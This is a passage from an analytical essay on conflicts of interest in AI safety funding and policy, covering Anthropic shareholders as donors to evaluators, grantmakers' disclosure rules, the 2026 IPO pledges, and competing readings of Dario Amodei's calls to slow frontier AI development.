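Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, according to Fortune (2025). That year the Amodeis and five others founded Anthropic. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined the company in January 2025. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* lists him among the people who sold Anthropic shares in April 2026, so his ties to the company are financial as well as personal.

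Open Philanthropy published its case for working closely with labs four years before Anthropic existed, so Anthropic's shares can't have caused that view, though they could make it harder to abandon. The friendships could have influenced the view, because they already existed in 2017.

### Investors who also pay for safety work

Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and now advises other donors too. Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, is the main donor behind another grantmaker, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021.

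Moskovitz reportedly moved his Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. That removes most of his prospect of personal gain, but he can still do more of what he considers good if the shares rise.

Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and he signed it. A general slowdown would hurt an investor in AI, so his support for the letter seems to go against his interest. However, a short pause would have cost him little, and it might have helped Anthropic catch up with OpenAI, which already had GPT-4.

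Michael Dickens briefly looked for financial conflicts of interest at four grantmakers. He reported finding them at Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund, but not at the Long-Term Future Fund. Dustin Moskovitz's investments in AI companies support the finding about Open Philanthropy, and Jaan Tallinn's support the one about the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger has been one of the people Manifund selects to decide where some of its money goes.

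The finding of no conflicts at the Long-Term Future Fund is harder to confirm. According to *Make Conflict of Interest Policies Public*, EA Funds, which runs the fund, repeatedly mentioned a conflict of interest policy on its website without linking to one, and shared a test version in a comment in January 2022. An outsider may find no conflict at a fund only because it discloses little. Dickens also recorded whether conflicts existed, but not how large they were or whether they had changed any grant.

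### What the disclosure rules cover

Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that the organization generally stopped publishing its personal ties in August 2017, five months after the OpenAI announcement, and removed most of the old disclosures from its website to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. The people approving a grant still consider these relationships, but outside readers usually can't tell how far to discount the decision because of them.

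Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires everyone who investigates grants to keep a list of relevant relationships and financial interests, and to update it at least once a year. The list covers relatives, partners, close friends and former employers. Depending on how serious a conflict is, the investigator may have to tell the people approving the grant, accept an independent reviewer or withdraw. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list. The policy generally discourages them from joining grantees' boards, although the main purpose of the OpenAI grant was a board seat.

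These are sensible rules for staff, but they don't cover the donors. The 2025 version of Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* didn't cover them either. An investigator whose best friend works at Anthropic can pass an application to a colleague, but the colleague spends the same donors' money. Coefficient could reduce this problem by publishing its main donors' holdings in AI companies alongside its AI grants. Donors could also commit several years of funding in advance, so that staff could make a grant the donors might dislike without worrying about next year's budget.

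### The money from Anthropic's public offering

Until recently, the largest such stakes belonged to a few early investors. Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 created thousands more potential donors. WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) reports that the company sold 956 million shares at $83 each, valuing it at around $1.5 trillion. The price rose on the first day but had fallen below $83 by 24 November, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*.

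Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offering price. But the company's filing calls the pledge "voluntary, revocable", as *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out. A month earlier, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) had valued the pledge about $30 billion lower, using the last private share price. The founders also sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, but that was less than 2% of their holdings.

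UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays TechCrunch's estimates of three other sources of money: gifts employees have pledged, shares the company will add to those gifts, and a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund.

| Source | Estimated value | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion at $83 a share | The founders keeping a promise they can withdraw |
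| Employees' pledges | About $23 billion | Employees keeping their promises, and the share price |
| Company's matching gifts | About $53 billion | Employees' gifts, and the share price |
| Public Benefit Fund | About $80 billion at $95 a share | The share price |

As of December 2026, most of this money has not yet reached a charity. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. But Protos reports that employees donated shares in August 2026 and that the company matched them with about 28 million more, worth $2 billion. The company adds one to three shares for each one donated, so the employees must have given shares worth roughly $0.7 billion to $2 billion.

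The charities' finances now depend on Anthropic's value. The Public Benefit Fund starts with 5% of the company and may receive another two percentage points if the company's value rises by more than half, which would make its holding worth more than twice as much as at the offering. The fund's stated purpose is to increase the benefits of AI, and it first committed $200 million to study how AI affects workers.

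The employees' own gifts matter more for safety research. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of this money would go to effective altruist and AI safety organisations. In March 2026, when the company was worth a quarter as much, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that the founders' pledge alone was nearly ten times everything Coefficient had ever given away. At the offering price, the pledge was worth almost 30 times Coefficient's total giving.

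### When lab employees pay the evaluators

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But according to Transformer, Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to review the company. A nonprofit that owns no Anthropic shares could therefore still depend on donations from shareholders.

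Suppose an evaluator spends $10 million a year and gets $4 million of it from Anthropic's employees. If it concludes that Anthropic should stop training its next model, and half of those donations stop, it will have to cut its budget by a fifth. Its managers can foresee this even if no one threatens them.

Soon after the Transformer article appeared, one effective altruist argued that the movement was drifting into this position without anyone choosing it. The movement had persuaded people that AI was dangerous. Some of them joined labs, became rich, and would now fund the groups that judge the labs. These donors would sincerely prefer work that is compatible with their company's survival, such as tests that feed into its voluntary policies, over work that implies the company should stop. The critic compared this to a drug company funding the institute that evaluates its drugs. The drugs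 may be good and the researchers honest, but the institute becomes less able to report that a drug doesn't work.

The donors' preferences could shift the balance of the field even if no group changed its opinions or lost a grant. Suppose groups that help labs manage risk have $50 million a year in total, and groups that want binding limits on labs have the same. New donors then add $300 million a year and give 80% of it to the groups that help labs. The groups that want binding limits now have $110 million, more than double what they had, but their share of the total has fallen from 50% to about 28%.

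The critic predicted that, if the worry is right, by 2031 money from Anthropic equity will make up more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that recommend binding limits will have grown more slowly than the rest. Slower growth alone would be weak evidence, because donors might honestly judge those groups less effective. Comparing these donors' choices with those of funders who hold no shares in AI companies would be more informative.

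Rowe worries about the whole effective altruism movement as well as its evaluators. When much of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, he writes, getting a project funded "basically required that you had a pulse and sounded like an EA". Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022, and he was later convicted of fraud. About six months before the collapse, Rowe drafted a warning about a political campaign that effective altruists were backing, but he never published it. In 2026 he felt the same unease and decided to say so. He fears that easy money will again lower standards and attract people who mainly want money or influence, though he doesn't accuse Anthropic of anything like fraud and thinks its work matters far more than FTX's did.

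A commenter objected that FTX's charitable fund supported only long-term projects, so work on poverty and animal welfare had remained underfunded. Rowe agreed that he had overgeneralized. But James Öz said he was seeing more groups "functionally cosplaying" an interest in effective altruism to get funding. If Öz is right, a grantmaker can't treat her applicants' agreement as independent support for her strategy, since some of them would claim to agree with whatever she believed.

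### Would independent money be better?

Investors can reply that they bought shares because they had studied the company, and that they understand it better than a foundation with no ties to it. They probably do understand its finances and leadership better. But that knowledge, like an employee's inside knowledge, doesn't extend to whether a campaign for an international treaty could succeed.

Donors can also reply that they won't keep the money. But like the founder who promised his shares to charity, they may still want a high share price so that they have more to give. Suppose a foundation holds $10 billion in AI shares, a slowdown would halve their value, and the foundation can save a life for every $5,000. After a slowdown, it would have $5 billion less to give and could save a million fewer people.

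That is an enormous loss, but a small one to someone who fears that AI could kill everyone. With eight billion people alive, a slowdown that reduced the chance of human extinction by just over one in 8,000 would save more lives on average than the foundation lost. A reader of Carlsmith's post about joining Anthropic similarly argued that being a rich philanthropist is no use if the world ends first. Another replied that nobody is likely to face such a clear choice. The effect of any one decision on the risk is so uncertain that even honourable people can talk themselves into the convenient answer.

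A better reason for accepting money from funders with conflicts of interest is that there are few others. In October 2025, Coefficient itself published an appeal for more funders of AI safety. It acknowledged that it provided a large share of the field's funding and asked others to correct its blind spots. Government institutes and foundations outside effective altruism pay for some of the work, but a group that accepted only money with no connection to AI might have to close.

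METR told the publication Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and that it is usually stricter in practice. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had no published policy on gifts from lab employees.

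METR's rule makes its findings more credible, but if the most scrupulous evaluators refuse the money and stay small while others hire, the public may end up relying on worse evaluations. Donors could spare evaluators this choice between independence and growth by selling their shares first and giving the proceeds, in one irrevocable gift, to a fund whose managers have no ties to AI companies. An evaluator with five years of guaranteed funding could publish a damaging report in the first year without losing any of it, though it would still have to think about who would renew the grant.

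### Which funding decisions deserve a second look

These ties cast most doubt on a funder's conclusion that working with labs is better than campaigning against them. They also cast doubt on a funder's preference for voluntary evaluations over binding limits, or its belief that the world is safer if the lab its donors own stays ahead. Karnofsky has argued for getting companies to do more to reduce risk in ways that don't slow them down. That could be the most practical approach, but it also costs shareholders the least.

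Holly Elmore, director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The refusal alone is weak evidence for her claim, since grantmakers turn down most groups and an impartial grantmaker might well have refused too. A written comparison between PauseAI US and the groups Coefficient did fund would be much more informative.

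Some grants go against the donors' apparent interests. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, which published Elmore's accusation and the concerns about Anthropic's donors. Transformer disclosed the connection. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported MIRI, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Such a halt would probably cause Tallinn's Anthropic shares to lose much of their value.

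Political gifts from Anthropic's employees are harder to interpret. The employees have given about $400,000 to campaigns supporting four candidates, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, who have both sponsored laws to regulate frontier AI. Such laws would restrict Anthropic, but the company has given $20 million to a group that backs Bores and other supporters of AI safety regulation, so these donors weren't defying their employer.

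As with the changes to Anthropic's policies, a few chosen examples prove little without the full list. People who don't know where the money came from could review all of a funder's AI grants and judge whether each project's success would help or hurt the labs the funder's donors have invested in. If the proportion of grants going to projects that would hurt those labs fell after the donors invested, but didn't fall at funders without such investments, the donors' investments would be a likely explanation.

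## Whether the same suspicion applies to critics and campaigners

People who distrust AI companies usually gain something from being believed too. A safety researcher is more important, and easier to fund, if AI is dangerous. A campaigner gains followers and donations when people are frightened. A sceptic who has spent years calling the danger exaggerated would lose face if it proved real, and a company can win customers while a rival holds back. Anyone who discounts a founder's case for building frontier models because she owns shares has a similar reason to discount what her critics say.

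### What critics stand to gain

A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of Lewis's essay applied the heuristic to LessWrong itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky had created the site partly to convince people that funding research on safe AI was the best use of resources. The reader didn't necessarily disagree with that conclusion, but was a little concerned that much of the reasoning on the site seemed to reach it regardless of where it started.

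When writers on a site founded to spread a belief agree with it, their agreement is weak evidence that the belief is true, as is agreement among employees of a company that recruits believers. Lewis's sign of trouble is more specific than agreement. If the site's writers came to think that powerful AI was much further off, but still concluded that funding safety research now was the best use of money, they would need to explain why such a large change in their views hadn't changed their conclusion. The reader gave no examples of this, so the comment is only a reason to look for some.

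Richard Ngo, while working at OpenAI, called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power. Its members raise large sums, seek influence in governments and companies, try to shape the values of AI models, favour people who share their fears for jobs and grants, and recruit students. Ngo wasn't accusing them of selfishness. Anyone who wants to achieve something large needs some power, and people who think a disaster is coming and that nobody else will act in time feel they need it urgently. But outsiders find it hard to tell these motives from ambition, because both lead to the same actions. If selfless and selfish groups are equally likely to gather power, watching a group do so reveals nothing about its motives.

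Ngo thinks outsiders often ignore stated motives and look at who would end up with the power. He finds this useful because many arguments are excuses for taking power. He suggested that the community work more on informing the public and on mechanisms that stop anyone from gaining too much control. This would also help outsiders judge the community, since an ambitious group would be reluctant to support limits on itself. Ngo had a stake too, because he worked for a company that the community often criticises. He wrote that he had focused on the community partly because people already assume that companies seek power.

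Sceptics have reputations to protect. *AI as Normal Technology* presents the view that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did, and that, if so, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse. Its writers announced that an expanded version would be their next book, which gives them a reason to keep believing it. They also tried to make predictions that could show whether they were wrong, but they didn't attach probabilities, which would have made the predictions easier to score.

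Campaigners gain attention when a warning spreads. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column hostile to AI regulation, reports that Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew 165 million views. It also reports that the first three accounts to amplify the post belonged to people whose groups had received money through Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, and that 76% of a sample of 3,500 accounts that reposted it were foreign. The column offers these findings as evidence of an organised effort, but groups that campaign about AI would share such a post whether or not anyone had organised it, and an international platform has many foreign users. The 76% can't be interpreted without the same figure for other widely shared posts.

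### One call to slow down, read two ways

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He wanted companies to let independent evaluators work inside them, and companies and governments to co-ordinate the pace. He noted that critics had already accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Townhall gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new major American airline.

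David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, had made that accusation a year earlier. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he said in October 2025 that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", which he thought threatened American startups. Sacks had a policy to defend, a plan in President Trump's main spending bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push* describes an article in which Amodei opposed that plan. But Sacks had already voiced his suspicion in May 2025, before Amodei's article appeared, so the article can't have caused it.

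On one reading, the call to slow down went against Anthropic's interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* points out that a slower pace could let rivals narrow its lead. Amodei also has a personal reason to want rapid progress. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within a decade.

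On the other reading, the call protected companies already at the top. If everyone slows down together, the leader stays in front and spends less on training. Audits are a fixed cost, which a large company can absorb more easily than a startup. Competitors who agree on how fast each will move would normally risk breaking antitrust law, and Amodei wanted the government to mediate or at least enable such talks. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* accepts that he may have some benevolent intentions but argues that his proposals would create a cartel.

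His rivals' reactions are weak evidence that the proposal was not just self-interested. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all supported it. If the plan had mainly preserved Anthropic's lead over them, they would probably have objected. But they might have supported it because they were alarmed too, or because it would protect all of them from newcomers.

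In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sacks, as a test, told the companies to slow down and ask for nothing in return. Sacks added that if they insisted on their own regulatory framework, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture."

It is fair to ask a company to slow down alone, because doing so means giving something up. A company's request for a law is much weaker evidence of its motives, since it could be trying to burden its competitors or could fear a reckless one.

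### What has happened since

On 30 November, soon after Anthropic's public offering, Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It described what Anthropic had done and what he wanted in a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises both, and they can be set against what each reading predicts:

| Question | If safety is the main aim | If protecting incumbents is the main aim | Position in early December 2026 |
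|---|---|---|---|
| Does Anthropic slow down before a law requires it? | Yes, at some cost | Only where it is cheap | It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and put general releases of new frontier models on hold |
| Whom would the law cover? | Companies with the most dangerous models | Small companies too | Frontier companies only |
| Could people still sue over harm? | Yes | Audits would replace lawsuits | Yes |
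| Could states pass stricter laws? | Yes | No, one federal rule would override them | Yes |
| Who would test the models? | People the companies don't choose | People the companies choose and pay | Government agencies or licensed outsiders, under the proposed law |

Most of the last column favours the safety reading, but a proposal is easy to write. Critics had published their predictions in September, so Amodei could answer them in November. Townhall, for instance, had complained that he didn't mention product liability, and in the sequel he supported keeping companies liable. Keeping them liable would be good for the public whatever his reasons, but his support is weak evidence of what those reasons were. Anthropic's requests while Congress drafts a bill will be better evidence.

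The delay is more informative because it put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. Amodei called it "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four new frontier models since mid-October. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it. Freedom Bunker also reports that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

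But outsiders can't check when the training would otherwise have started. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, notes that Anthropic had also released two new models earlier in November. Democrats who might write new AI laws were also about to take control of Congress. Suppose a company that mainly wanted protection from competitors would announce such a delay 40% of the time, and one that mainly wanted safety would do so 70% of the time. The delay would then raise the probability that Anthropic mainly wanted safety from 50% to 64%.

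Amodei also wants a law that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. A company might choose a short wait because it was afraid of falling behind, or because it wanted credit for waiting without the full delay. The full rule would be a heavy burden on Anthropic, though, because Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its systems.

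The capture reading is more plausible when the rivals affected are companies just behind the frontier. Amodei would let an agency block models above certain levels of ability unless their safety had improved to match, but he hasn't said where those levels should be. Townhall puts Meta's open models, which anyone can download, about four months behind the best closed ones. Rules that open models couldn't meet would remove some of Anthropic's cheapest competition. They might still be good rules, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it.

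The choice of evaluators also needs watching. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. That contract gives Accenture a financial reason to please Anthropic.

Both readings can be partly right. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. People can also support a rule while distrusting whoever proposed it. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks AI needs regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

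### A charge that fits everyone

A chief executive can hardly avoid being accused of self-interest. If he warns about AI, he can be accused of frightening people into protecting his company, and if he reassures them, of selling its products. An accusation that fits both statements can't help anyone choose between them. Critics of suspicious convergence can likewise object that the heuristic as a whole proves too much.

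Linchuan Zhang raised this worry about his own 2021 essay on motivated reasoning in effective altruism. He argued that motivated reasoning is common everywhere and that effective altruists have no special protection from it. They often start with strong views about the answer and rarely get quick feedback when they are wrong.

Zhang added that even unbiased people can leave the public with a biased impression. Suppose 100 people estimate the value of a cryptocurrency, and only the most optimistic start companies and promote it. The public will hear inflated estimates even though nobody reasoned badly. Similarly, much of the advice about whether to work at an effective altruist organisation comes from people who work at one.

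He quoted a consultant whom a startup had paid well to assess a medical device. About ten years after the work ended, the consultant reread the analysis and found that nearly every choice had slightly favoured the device, though it had all felt objective at the time. Reviewers had not noticed because each estimate looked reasonable by itself, as the small errors in the seven-part safety case would.

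This suggests a test for bias. Honest mistakes should make a charity look worse about as often as they make it look better, so if careful rechecks nearly always lower the estimates, the originals were biased upward. Zhang found several examples of this pattern. In one, the career advice organization 80,000 Hours had counted the people whose plans it had changed. When an outside researcher questioned some of them in more detail, several described a smaller influence.

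But rechecks can also lower estimates when nobody is biased, because the project that looks most promising tends to be one whose value was overestimated. Zhang admitted that he had looked for examples that supported his case. He later wrote that they showed there was some motivated reasoning in the movement but not how much, and that a proper study would need a representative sample.

A year after publishing the essay, Zhang relayed criticisms of it that he accepted. He had treated effective altruists as a single group, although a few central people made the most important decisions and his examples hardly applied to them. He had also criticised what people did, when what they failed to do may have mattered more. He said in his defence that private reasoning and inaction are hard to criticise because there is so little to examine.

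Zhang's own main complaint was that the essay had caused a lot of argument without improving any decision that he knew of. A reader replied that people might have changed their minds without telling him, and that 11 other forum posts had cited the essay. Zhang wasn't sure the citations had done any good.

The heuristic would cast suspicion too widely only if having a stake were enough to trigger it. Lewis also requires the match between a person's conclusion and their interests to be improbable without bias. A safety researcher who says AI is dangerous has a stake in saying so, but the match is unsurprising because people who think AI is dangerous are the ones who go into safety research. If she also says that her own method is the most promising of the 20 being tried, that match is improbable, and she should be able to show how she compared them.

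### Why the suspicions don't cancel

*Analogies between scaling labs and misaligned superintelligent AI* criticises AI companies for seeking power, hiding information and escaping control. A Google DeepMind employee, who declared the conflict of interest, replied that much of this criticism could apply just as easily to individual safety researchers. The piece's writer agreed but thought it mattered much less, because a researcher has far less money and power than a company. Another reader added that some individuals are very powerful too.

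When two people have equal and opposite stakes, their claims can cancel out as evidence. Suppose a journalist thinks it 30% likely that AI companies need strict legal limits. A campaigner says they do, which she would say 95% of the time if they did and 70% if they didn't. An executive says they don't, which he would say 95% of the time if they didn't and 70% if they did. The two likelihood ratios multiply to 1, so the journalist stays at 30%.

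Now suppose the executive has much more to lose, and would reject limits 98% of the time if they were unnecessary and 90% if they were needed. After hearing both speakers, the journalist should move to about 35%. Both are biased, but the campaigner's answer is stronger evidence because it depends more on whether limits are needed.

For agreement between two people to be strong evidence, their interests must also be opposed on the specific question. A safety researcher at a lab and a campaigner both become more important if AI is dangerous, so their agreement that it is dangerous is weaker evidence than it seems. Their interests are opposed on whether the lab should close, because the researcher would lose her job. If both think it should close, their agreement is much better evidence.

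Finally, some people have more direct control over decisions than others. An executive can start a dangerous training run on his own authority. A campaigner with a bad idea for a law has to get it past legislators, officials and courts. If each would independently stop half of all bad ideas, only one in eight would get through. A bad law can still do great harm, because it binds every company and could delay lifesaving cures. A campaigner who helps to draft laws therefore deserves more scrutiny than one who only writes about them.

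### Distrusting every pleasant conclusion

Someone who takes suspicious convergence too far may start to reject conclusions because they are pleasant. Suppose the researcher from the earlier examples has two job offers, and the correlation between how well a job serves her and how much good it does is 0.5. The job that serves her better will then also do more good two times in three. If she always takes the other job to prove that she isn't biased, she will choose the one that does more good only one time in three, which is worse than choosing at random. Her rule would help if the correlation were negative, as it can be on a shortlist, but comparing how much good the jobs do would work better still.

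Critics can make a similar mistake when they demand sacrifices as proof of sincerity. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei was very concerned about AI but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Delaying it would have been good evidence that he meant what he said, but it is less clear that it would have made AI safer. Selling shares to the public gave Anthropic more owners who want profits, but it also made the company warn investors that safety might conflict with its commercial interests. According to Asianet Newsable, Sacks told Amodei to explain how Anthropic could make AI safe or "step aside and let someone else lead it". Resigning would also have shown that Amodei was sincere, but it might have left the company to someone less worried about AI.

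A sacrifice shows how strongly a person believes something, not whether it is true. A man might give up a fortune because he is wrongly certain that AI will kill everyone next year. If people trusted speakers according to how much they had given up, he would have more influence than a researcher who kept her salary and correctly thought the risk was 5%.

Zhang cited the warning about surprising and suspicious convergence in his essay. He was also wary of asking individuals to make sacrifices to fix how an institution reasons. He wanted effective altruists to work on their own biases too, but he thought the movement should pay relatively independent people to check its main organisations' estimates.
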